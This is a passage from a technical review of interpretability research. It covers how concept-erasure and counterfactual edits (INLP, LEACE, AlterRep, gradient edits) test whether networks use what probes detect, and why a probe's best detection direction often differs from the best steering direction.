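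Erasure was also incomplete when applied to earlier layers. With the word visible, erasing coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered the scores of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points, because those layers had recovered most of what a linear probe could read. A property may also matter at one depth and not at another. With the word hidden, erasing phrase starts did the most harm in layers 5 and 7, so the result at the last layer doesn't mean that BERT never uses phrase boundaries.

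### The same experiment with smaller edits

INLP removed 738 directions to erase dependency labels, and BERT's activations have only 768 entries. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties with methods that remove far less. The table gives word prediction accuracy in percent, which was 94.1 before any edit:

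| Edit | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random, as many directions as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random, as many directions as LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than the real edit for two of the three properties, so those results gave no evidence that BERT uses those two. Mean projection and LEACE did more harm than their random controls in every case. BERT therefore does seem to use this information, but its performance depends on it much less than the original figures suggested. Erasing dependency labels reduced performance by 87 points in the first study and by about 7 with LEACE.

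The random control probably biased the comparison against INLP by removing more dimensions than INLP did. For dependency labels, it used 779 random directions, which is enough to remove all 768 dimensions. INLP's directions overlap, so they remove fewer dimensions. In the version with hidden words, 738 of them reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 425.

The same control is easy for LEACE to pass, because removing 41 random directions from a 768-dimensional space barely changes an activation. Almost any edit along directions that carry real information would do more harm. Passing the control shows that the edit removed something BERT needs, but that could be a property correlated with the target.

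Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the labels back, and accuracy rose to between 96.6% and 96.8% after mean projection or LEACE for all three properties, and to 87.1% after INLP for dependency labels. The figures for mean projection and LEACE exceed the unedited model's 94.1%, so the labels and retraining must have done more than repair the damage.

### Moving an activation across the probe's boundary

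Changing a concept's value allows a more specific prediction than erasing the concept. If the network uses the concept, the output should change to a particular alternative, which random damage is unlikely to produce.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduced a linear method for this called AlterRep. In the sentence "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the right verb is "is", because the blank is outside the relative clause "the officers love" and the verb must agree with "skater". If BERT uses the clause's boundaries to choose the verb, making the blank look as if it were inside the clause should push BERT towards "are".

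AlterRep starts with the directions $w_1, \dots, w_m$ that INLP finds for "inside a relative clause". They are at right angles to one another, and we can scale each to length 1. Let $h_N$ be what is left of the activation after projecting them all out. The two edited versions are

$$h^{+} = h_N + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i, \qquad h^{-} = h_N - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i.$$

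Each of the original classifiers labels $h^{+}$ as inside the clause and $h^{-}$ as outside it. For example, if $h = (-0.5, 3)$, the only direction is $(1,0)$, and $\alpha = 4$, then $h^{+} = (2,3)$ and $h^{-} = (-2,3)$, with the second entry unchanged.

They used eight directions and trained the classifiers only on sentences with past-tense verbs, which have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so that the edit would be less likely to change number directly. In BERT-base, moving the blank "inside" raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points. Moving it "outside" lowered that probability, which was only 8% to begin with, by at most 2 points. In sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, it lowered the probability by up to 16 points.

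As predicted, the edits had no significant effect when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, or when the sentence had no relative clause. Edits along random sets of eight directions didn't produce the pattern. Directions learned from one kind of relative clause also worked on other kinds, though less well.

The effects appeared only in layers 5 to 8 of 12, although probes could read the clause boundaries accurately at every layer. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that BERT uses the information in those middle layers, but they are more cautious about the layers where the edit had no effect. Since AlterRep is linear and BERT's layers aren't, the edit could have missed an encoding that the network uses.

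### Edits through a nonlinear probe

Gradient edits, like those made through the nonlinear probe in the Othello experiments, can follow a curved boundary. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) used them to choose between two readings of an ambiguous sentence. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the missing verb is "were" if the sentence means that she saw both of them falling, and "was" if it means that she saw the boy and that the dog was falling.

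Their probes predicted either the distance between pairs of words in a sentence's grammatical tree or the depth of each word in the tree. In a BERT model trained to fill in missing words, edits made with the distance probes moved the predictions towards the verb that fitted the chosen reading. A three-layer nonlinear probe worked better than a linear one. Edits made with the depth probes had no consistent effect.

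A gradient edit can resemble an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an input makes a classifier fail. Tucker and colleagues partly guard against this by using ambiguous sentences, so each edit is meant to produce a valid reading of the sentence, and the prediction should change to fit that reading.

The researchers ran the same test on a BERT model trained to answer questions. The probes were accurate on this model too, but changing their readings had small and inconsistent effects on its answers. The researchers suggested that the model might not use the syntax that the probes detected.

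A follow-up study, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022), showed that such a negative result can be fragile. The researchers suspected that BERT stored the same syntactic information more than once and that the probe and the network used different copies. They split the 768 entries of a question-answering model's activations into halves and estimated how much information each half held about a word's depth in the tree. The halves held 2.7 and 2.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the whole activation held only 2.8, rather than the 5.5 expected if the halves had held separate information.

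To solve this, they hid a random subset of the entries from the probe at each training step. A probe that relies on one copy fails whenever that copy is hidden, so it learns to use them all, and a gradient edit then changes them all. Edits through these "dropout probes", including edits based on depth, had larger effects on the model that fills in missing words. They also found evidence that a question-answering model used syntax, and improved its performance by adding syntactic information to its activations. The earlier edit therefore probably failed because it was incomplete. But an edit spread over more entries is also more likely to change something else.

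### Measuring completeness and edit selectivity

In most of these studies, researchers could only infer from the final output whether an edit had been complete and selective. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues tried to measure completeness and selectivity directly and to compare six kinds of edit.

Researchers have often used subject-verb agreement to test whether networks use what probes find. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), for example, looks for encodings of number that BERT relies on when it solves the task. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", BERT should give a higher probability to "locks" than to "lock". The edit should change the number of the subject, "boy", without changing the number of "keys", the noun just before the blank, which doesn't affect which verb is correct.

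Canby and colleagues took the sentences from Wikipedia. They used 40% to train the probes that guided the edits, 40% to train separate validation probes, and the rest for testing. In ordinary text, the two nouns are often both singular or both plural, so a validation probe trained on it might partly detect the number of the wrong noun. To prevent this, they chose the validation probes' training sentences so that the two nouns' grammatical numbers were independent. They left the correlation in the editing probes' training data because researchers can't always remove it in practice.

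At BERT's final layer, the validation probes were 99.4% accurate for the subject and 88.4% accurate for the other noun. To score an edit, Canby and colleagues compared the probabilities that these probes gave before and after it. They measured the difference between two sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, with the total variation distance:

$$\delta(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z |P(z) - Q(z)|$$

For a counterfactual edit, let $\hat P$ be the validation probe's probabilities for the subject's number after the edit, and let $P^*$ put all the probability on the intended value. Completeness is

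$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*).$$

For erasure, the target is a uniform distribution $U$ over the $k$ possible values, and a factor rescales the result to run from 0 to 1:

$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P, U)$$

Edit selectivity compares the probabilities for the other noun before the edit, $Q$, with those after it, $\hat Q$:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat Q, Q)}{m}, \qquad m = \max\big(1-\min Q,\; \max Q\big)$$

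Here $m$ is the largest possible change. The overall score, called reliability, is the harmonic mean $2cs/(c+s)$. It is low whenever either $c$ or $s$ is low, so an edit that does nothing can't score well just by being perfectly selective.

Suppose an edit is meant to make the subject plural, and the validation probe then gives plural a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. If the probability that the other noun is singular falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the distance is 0.2 and $m$ is 0.8. Edit selectivity is then 0.75, and reliability is 0.82. If the edit had been meant to erase the subject's number, the same probability of 0.9 for plural would give a completeness of 0.2.

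Three of the six edits were gradient edits through a nonlinear probe, borrowed from research on adversarial attacks. The simplest, FGSM, changes every entry by the same amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the loss for the new value $z'$:

$$h' = h - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_h\,\mathrm{loss}(p(h), z')\big)$$

PGD takes many smaller steps but never moves an entry more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. AutoAttack combines several attacks. The table gives the results at BERT's final layer, using the strength at which each method was most reliable:

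| Edit | Kind | Completeness | Edit selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear, erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear, erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

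No method met both premises. Stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective. AlterRep always gave the subject the intended number, according to the validation probe, but it also noticeably changed the probe's reading for the other noun.

The gradient edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while INLP and RLACE came last in almost every layer. FGSM and PGD at layer 4 achieved the best balance of any method at any layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its earlier layers, so evidence for linear representations at the final layer may not apply to earlier ones. But as the Othello case showed, a nonlinear edit can succeed by changing simpler linear features, so its success alone doesn't show how BERT stores number.

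They also passed the edited final-layer activations to BERT's prediction step. Before the edit, BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time. After AlterRep, it was almost always wrong at most strengths. General damage would more likely lower accuracy to about 50%, so this is strong evidence that the edit reversed something BERT uses to choose the verb.

It is less clear that this was the subject's number. BERT nearly always chose the right verb form, so the subject's number almost always matched the number of the verb it was about to predict. At the final layer, a probe trained to read one could equally be reading the other. An edit at an earlier layer could better distinguish the two, but AlterRep was less reliable there.

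### Probes that judge probes

The scores for completeness and selectivity depend on how well the validation probes represent the network. A validation probe can miss a copy of the concept, just as an editing probe can. If both probes rely on a copy that the network ignores, the edit scores 1 for completeness but doesn't change the output. This can happen even if the probes are trained on separate data, because probes trained on the same kind of activations for the same task may learn to use the same entries.

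The scores also depended on the validation probe. Canby and colleagues mainly used nonlinear probes. With linear ones, the methods' ranking at each layer stayed the same, but AlterRep, INLP and RLACE scored lower on selectivity, and INLP and RLACE scored higher on completeness. Selectivity also covered only one other property, so an edit that preserved the number of "keys" but garbled the meaning of the sentence could still have scored well.

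Erasure raises a further problem, because an activation without grammatical number doesn't correspond to any real input. We can replace "boy" with "boys", but English has no version of the noun that is neither singular nor plural. The validation probes weren't trained on such activations, so their readings may be unreliable. Canby and colleagues think this explains the low scores for INLP and RLACE better than any fault in those methods. In their experiment, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and AlterRep had 1.00, even though both used the same classifiers.

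A low completeness score for erasure therefore doesn't mean the information is still there. In the worked example at the start of this report, the mean difference was $(4,0)$ and the probe output "present" when the first entry was above 2. Projecting out this direction sets the first entry to 0 for every input. A new probe then can't detect the concept, but the old probe classifies every input as "absent" with high confidence.

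Like the old probe, the network's later layers aren't retrained after the edit. They may treat an erased concept as having a definite value, and the output may change for that reason. Canby and colleagues' measure is therefore suited to testing what a network uses, though it is a poor measure of the information left. LEACE would do better in this example because it preserves the overall average, so it would set the first entry to 2, exactly on the probe's boundary. Canby and colleagues didn't test LEACE, so their results don't show that every kind of erasure would score badly.

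### A placebo direction in a chess network

A random direction controls for the size of an edit but not for its content. A better control is a placebo edit, which is equally large but follows a direction that carries information without representing the concept.

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) tried this on a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess without searching through future moves. The concept was the absolute pin, where a piece can't legally move because moving would expose its own king to attack. A linear probe detected pins better than baselines using the raw board, an untrained network or random labels. Editing the activations along the mean difference for pins also changed the network's estimate of how good a position was. Together, these results would usually count as good evidence that the network uses the concept.

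The placebo direction represented a broader concept, that a king and a piece such as a rook or bishop are in line. It was almost at right angles to the pin direction, yet an edit of the same size along it changed the network's estimate more. This doesn't prove that the network ignores pins, since every pin involves such an alignment. The network may use the alignment as well as pins, or instead of them. But because the placebo edit had a larger effect, the effect of the pin edit isn't specific evidence that the network uses pins.

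The edit's measured effect also depended on which output was examined. The network sorts its estimates into ranges, and the pin edit often moved an estimate into a different range but rarely changed the network's recommended move. A researcher who looked only at the estimates would have overstated how much the edit affected play.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, consider a case in which removing property A and removing property B change the output in the same way. Even if both edits are perfectly selective, they can't show on their own which property explains the network's behaviour.

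### Steering one concept and moving several

Canby and colleagues checked for side effects on one other property. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked at several properties at once in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and tested the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

Mueller and colleagues made their edits with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild each activation from a small number of active features. Most of these features predicted only one of the four concepts, so the researchers expected that steering a feature would change the concept it predicted and little else.

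For each value of a concept, such as "positive sentiment", they chose the feature that correlated with it best and set it to five times its highest normal strength. A probe at the model's final layer then measured the change in every concept. They scored selectivity by dividing the size of the intended change by the sum of the changes in the other concepts:

$$\frac{|\Delta_{\text{target}}|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_j|}$$

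This measure can exceed 1, unlike the one Canby and colleagues used. The average ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and how strongly two of the concepts were correlated in the training data. These averages are below 1, so the side effects together were larger than the intended change. But the side effects are summed over many values of the other concepts, so the target may still have changed more than any one of those values. Some features were much more selective than the average.

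The experiment ruled out interference between the features as the explanation. Steering two features together changed a concept by almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each alone, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. Suppose one feature raises positive sentiment by 2 and past tense by 1, and another raises them by 0.5 and 3. Steering both raises sentiment by 2.5 and tense by 4. The effects add up exactly, even though each feature changes both concepts. Showing that two features don't interact therefore doesn't show that either is selective.

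These experiments show why measuring only the target concept is risky. If Mueller and colleagues hadn't also measured the other three concepts, every feature in the study could have looked like a successful way to control its concept. But the experiments used artificial sentences, strong edits and autoencoder features, so we can't infer from them how often an edit along a probe's direction would have such side effects.

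## Why is the best direction for detecting a concept often not the best for changing behaviour?

A good linear probe detects a concept partly by cancelling noise, so an edit along its direction also changes the features it uses to cancel that noise. Many steering experiments still use a probe's direction, on the assumption that the best direction for detecting a concept is also the best for changing it.

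### How a good detector differs from the mean difference

Suppose the activations of each class follow a bell curve around their average, and both classes have the same covariance $\Sigma_W$. The linear probe with the highest possible AUROC then has the direction

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1} v,$$

where $v$ is the mean difference. Multiplying by the inverse lowers the weight of directions along which examples of the same class vary widely. If the entries all had the same variance and did not covary, $w$ and $v$ would point the same way.

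Let the mean difference be $(1,0)$, and let both entries have variance 1 within each class and a correlation of 0.9. Then

$$\Sigma_W^{-1}v = \frac{1}{0.19}\,(1,\,-0.9),$$

so the best detector points along $(1,-0.9)$. Scores along $(1,-0.9)$ and along $(1,0)$ both have class averages that are 1 apart. Within a class, however, the scores have a standard deviation of 1 along the mean difference and only 0.44 along the detector, where most of the shared noise cancels. The AUROC is 0.76 for the mean difference and 0.95 for the detector.

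Steering by adding the mean difference moves the average activation without the concept, $(0,0)$, exactly to the average with it, $(1,0)$. Adding the detector instead moves it to $(1,-0.9)$, which lowers the second entry even though the classes do not differ there. When an activation with the concept has a first entry of 1, its second entry averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.44. The edited activation's second entry is therefore about two standard deviations below the average that later layers normally receive with that first entry.

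Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014, in a paper on brain imaging, how to convert a probe's weights into the pattern along which the data vary with its score. The conversion multiplies the weights by $\Sigma_h$, the covariance of all the activations together. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that for the best detector the result always points along the mean difference. In the example, if the classes are equally common,

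$$\Sigma_h w = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.44 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

LEACE, too, measures along one direction and edits along the other.

Which direction steers better depends on the later layers, so this geometry alone does not settle the question. If those layers computed the same weighted sum as the detector, a push of length 1 along the detector would raise that sum by 1.35, while a push of the same length along the mean difference would raise it by only 1, making the detector the more efficient steering direction. We need experiments to find out what real networks respond to.

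### Testing the directions in between

Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole family of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} v$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With $\lambda = 0$ the formula gives the best detector, and as $\lambda$ grows the direction turns towards the mean difference. In the two-entry example, it gives:

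| $\lambda$ | Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(1,-0.90)$ | 0.95 |
| 1 | $(1,-0.45)$ | 0.87 |
| 10 | $(1,-0.08)$ | 0.78 |
| Mean difference | $(1,0)$ | 0.76 |

In a real network, the best detector usually needs $\lambda$ above 0. Researchers estimate the covariance matrix, which has thousands of rows, from fewer examples than rows, so it has no inverse until they add a positive amount to its diagonal. Sadeghi and Becker measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per entry.

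A strong enough push in almost any direction changes a model's output, so they compared directions at the same side effect on unrelated text. They measured the side effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_t p_0(t)\,\log\frac{p_0(t)}{p_T(t)},$$

where $p_0(t)$ and $p_T(t)$ are the probabilities of the next token $t$ without and with steering. The divergence is 0 if steering changes nothing. They averaged it over 200 neutral sentences and read off each direction's steering effect at the strength where the average reached a fixed value between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats. For comparison, if two equally likely tokens moved to 53% and 47%, the divergence would be 0.0018 nats.

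They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in how much more likely the model was to give the true answer than the best false one. For sentiment, they cut off a review, added "Overall, the experience was" and measured the shift from negative to positive words. The ranges below include every tested value that was statistically indistinguishable from the best one. The last two columns show the steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$, near the best detector, divided by the effect of the mean difference.

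| Concept and model | Best AUROC | Best $\lambda/\tau$ for detection | Best $\lambda/\tau$ for steering | Relative effect at $\tau$ | Same, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | 1–3 | 316 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | 1 | 100–316 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 3 | 32 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
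| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 3 | 32 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | 1 | 10–32 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was. The mean difference itself was a much worse detector, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 cases. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer the model at all. Their rule allowed the best ranges for detection and steering to overlap, but in 55 of the 60 cases they did not.

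The mean difference was not always the best steering direction. For sentiment, an intermediate direction chosen on one half of the test data had a 27% to 56% larger effect than the mean difference on the other half. But the probe's inputs were long reviews, while the edit was applied to short prompts. When both used the same texts, this gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, intermediate directions were clearly better only at some layers. The Gemma result of 1.30 in the table arose mainly because the mean difference lost two-thirds of its effect under the new prompt.

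The weak steering of the detectors has a simple partial explanation. Suppose behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. A direction's effect relative to the mean difference should then be

$$\frac{a_\lambda}{a_v}\,\cos(w_\lambda, v),$$

where $a_\lambda$ and $a_v$ are the strengths that the two directions can reach at the same side effect. Near the detector, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push just 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. The formula predicted the shape of all six steering curves well, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. It underestimated the intermediate directions for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so some movement at right angles to the mean difference also helped there.

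The separation was weaker for a third concept, whether the model would be unable to answer a question correctly. In Qwen and Gemma, steering with the probe made the model say "I don't know" about as often as steering with the mean difference did. Sadeghi and Becker calculated every direction from the formula above, so the figures may differ for probes trained by logistic regression.

### Carrying directions from one model to another

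Steering directions and probes also need different conversions when researchers want to reuse them in another model. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models on neutral text. If $M_{A\to B}$ converts activations of model A into activations of model B, it also converts A's steering direction. To use A's probe on model B, however, we first have to convert B's activations back, which gives the probe

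$$w_{A\to B} = M_{B\to A}^{\top}\, w_A.$$

Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, these percentages measure different things. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps. The 12 comparisons cover only three models.

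### Could the two directions be one?

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) offer a rival explanation in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They argue that the directions for detecting and steering a concept represent the same thing but look different because the ordinary dot product is the wrong way to measure angles between activations.

An inner product is a general rule for measuring lengths and angles. It has the form $\langle x, y\rangle = x^\top M y$ for a suitable matrix $M$, and choosing $M = I$ gives the dot product. We can write a probe's score with any such rule:

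$$w \cdot h = \langle M^{-1}w,\; h\rangle$$

The vector $M^{-1}w$ then represents the probe. In the two-entry example, choosing $M = \Sigma_W^{-1}$ gives $M^{-1}w = \Sigma_W w = v$, so the probe's vector equals the mean difference.

Park and colleagues choose a "causal inner product" that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, such as the language of a word and its grammatical gender. They estimate it from the covariance of the vectors the model uses to score possible output words. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions only in the ordinary geometry, so their results are compatible with this account. On either account, adding a probe's raw weights to an activation is usually the wrong edit. But the causal inner product converts each probe into a single steering direction for all inputs, and there is evidence that the most effective direction varies between inputs.

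### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) analyses why a direction can work on one input and fail on another. It measures a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it, such as "cannot" for refusal. Let $r$ be a list with a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for every other token, and let $p$ be the model's next-token probabilities. Their total probability is then $q = r \cdot p$.

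Adding a small vector $u$ to the activation changes the model's logits, which are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities, by about $Ju$. The matrix $J$ records how quickly each logit changes with each entry of the activation. The resulting change in $q$ is approximately

$$\underbrace{\sigma_p(Ju)}_{\text{capacity}} \times \underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \times \underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,\, Ju)}_{\text{alignment}},$$

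where the standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation run over the vocabulary and weight each token by its probability.

Capacity is the amount by which the push changes the logits of likely tokens relative to one another. A push that raises them all equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it has no capacity. Responsiveness equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. It is 0.5 when the concept's tokens have half the probability but only about 0.1 when they have 1%, so an unlikely concept is hard to promote. Alignment is positive if the push tends to raise the logits of the concept's tokens more than those of other tokens, and negative if it tends to raise them less.

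Suppose the next word is "warm" with probability 0.2, "cold" with probability 0.3 and "old" with probability 0.5, and only "warm" expresses the concept. A push that raises only the logit of "warm" changes the concept's probability at a rate of $0.4 \times 0.4 \times 1 = 0.16$ per unit. A push that raises only the logit of "old" changes it at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.4 \times (-0.5) = -0.10$ per unit. The second push has more capacity (0.5 compared with 0.4), but it makes the concept less likely.

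Shafran and Geva measured these quantities for 50 concepts in models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Capacity was concentrated in few directions. The median effective number of directions that affect the output was between 23 and 47 depending on the model, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. At equal length, mean differences had 26.4% more capacity than probe directions, which had 37.6% more than random directions.

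One test of responsiveness measured where the added probability went during steering. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of it went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely, so steering mostly affected the choice among words the model was already likely to produce.

They also calculated the direction that would promote a concept most on each input. For most models, the best directions for the same concept on two different inputs had a cosine below 0.2. A direction taken from another input had less than 10% of the best direction's alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones. This is a problem for any account that gives each concept a single steering direction, though less so for Park and colleagues, whose theory concerns the last layer, than for researchers who steer in the middle of a network.

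Even within a single prompt, the predicted effect of a push depends on the token where it is applied. The researchers pushed towards "green" at different tokens in "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The final token had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but its alignment was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The predicted effect on the answer was 3.2 times larger at "green", seven tokens earlier.

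Finally, they steered on 16,000 web texts and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity cut the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could make the edit suppress its own concept. The formula nearly guarantees this pattern for tiny edits, so the experiment mainly shows that the approximation still works for edits of the size they used.

### Restricting a probe to directions that matter

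If probes use directions with little effect on the output, preventing them from doing so should improve steering. The square of a push's capacity is $u^\top G u$, where

$$G = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J.$$

For each concept, Shafran and Geva averaged $G$ over the training texts and kept the 128 directions with the most capacity. They then trained a linear probe as usual, but projected it back into the space spanned by those directions after every step. They call the result a causal probe.

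A language model judged how strongly the steered text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The median combined score was 118% higher with causal probes than with ordinary probes in Gemma, 57% higher in Qwen, 23% higher in Mistral and 17% higher in Llama. Median detection accuracy was only slightly lower with causal probes, at 90.4% compared with 93.8%. The ordinary probes' small advantage in detection therefore came from directions that were nearly useless for steering.

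Causal probes often steered models only about as well as the mean difference, which takes much less computation. Their advantage is that a single direction can both detect a concept and change behaviour reasonably well. Researchers can also learn a direction from the outcomes of edits instead of from labels, which removes the detection task.

### Comparing detection and steering on the same concepts

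Wattenberg and Viégas had called it the "predict/control discrepancy" when the features that predict a behaviour differ from those that steer it. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) studied this discrepancy in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, which was among the first systematic comparisons of how well different methods steer. They tried to make four models mention ten simple topics, such as coffee or San Francisco. The logit lens, which uses the model's own output word vectors as directions, generally worked better than probes, which they suggest had learned spurious correlations. Asking for the topic in the prompt did less damage to the text than editing activations.

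*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tests detection and steering on texts that a language model writes with or without a given concept. According to Sadeghi and Becker's summary, probes and mean differences can detect a concept equally well but have different effects when used for steering. A detection score is therefore a poor guide for choosing between steering directions. In the Gemma-2 models, the mean difference was the best detector, but prompting steered better than every method that edited activations.

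A probe's advantage over the mean difference depends on the covariance and on how researchers apply the probe to the text, so the mean difference's success as a detector on the benchmark need not conflict with the geometry. The benchmark scores every token and keeps the highest score. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that read only the last token. Across six models and six datasets, a logistic probe with a tuned penalty averaged 86.6% accuracy at the best layer, about four points more than the mean difference.

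Gao and colleagues also used their probes to steer, and report a success rate of 100%. But they counted an edit as successful if it moved the probe's own probability to an extreme value, which a strong enough push always achieves. In a separate test, a language model judge favoured their directions over those from another estimation method, but that method was not the mean difference. Mean differences were more stable on average across layers when the researchers dropped 20% of the training data. A probe has to estimate how to cancel noise as well as where the classes differ, so it is more prone to error when there are few examples.

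Choosing directions by a better criterion can change a method's ranking. Sparse autoencoders had performed poorly at steering on the benchmark. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised procedure to choose and label the autoencoders' features, which then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a reference method that trains a small addition to the model's weights.

### Value directions at right angles

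Probe and steering directions can be almost unrelated. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) studied four values, including factual accuracy and social justice, in answers to questions about climate change. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosines between each value's probe direction and its steering direction ranged from 0.01 to 0.09. Two random directions in a space of that size have an average absolute cosine of 0.012. Pan and colleagues conclude that the probe directions are "causally inert".

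The evidence is weaker than the cosines suggest, because the two directions came from different comparisons. The probes were trained to detect whether a question involved a value. Each steering direction was the average change in activations when a prompt gave the model a persona that emphasised that value. A question about social justice may not put the model in the same state as an instruction to argue for it.

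The steering results also contradict the conclusion. Pan and colleagues had a judge compare steered answers with unsteered ones. They calculated the net effect as the share of comparisons in which steering increased emphasis on the intended value, minus the average share for the other three values. In Llama-3.2-3B, the net effect was 5.8 percentage points for probe directions and 5.9 for persona directions. Nearly unrelated directions can therefore steer about equally well, although both had little effect here.

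The persona directions had a different fault. They were too similar to one another, with cosines between 0.54 and 0.87 in the smaller model, apparently because every persona made the model more opinionated. Pan and colleagues removed the push's components along the directions for the other values, which raised the net effect to 14.0% in the smaller model but only from 1.0% to 3.4% in the larger one. A mean difference includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples, so removing part of it can make steering more specific.

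### Readable errors that steering did not correct

Some properties are hard to change by steering, even when researchers try many directions. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied mistakes that Llama-3.1-8B made on medical exam questions. It labelled a wrong answer as "overthinking" if the model had answered the same question correctly in at least six of ten attempts. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common kind. Distinguishing them from correct answers was easier, with 81.5% accuracy.

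Liu then tried 29 versions of linear steering, using mean differences, probe weights, several layers at once and sets of up to five directions. None reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. The main version changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to 2.4. The same code did steer the model's refusals, so a programming error is unlikely to explain these results.

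The edits were also strong enough to change many answers. In three versions that Liu examined closely, they changed 38% to 56% of the answers, but they did more harm than good. Pushing activations along the direction from wrong answers in general towards correct ones lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Projecting out the mean difference for overthinking lowered it by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 on average. The overthinking direction apparently overlaps with information that the model needs to answer correctly. A small nonlinear network trained to edit the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so overthinking may be partly separable from that information.

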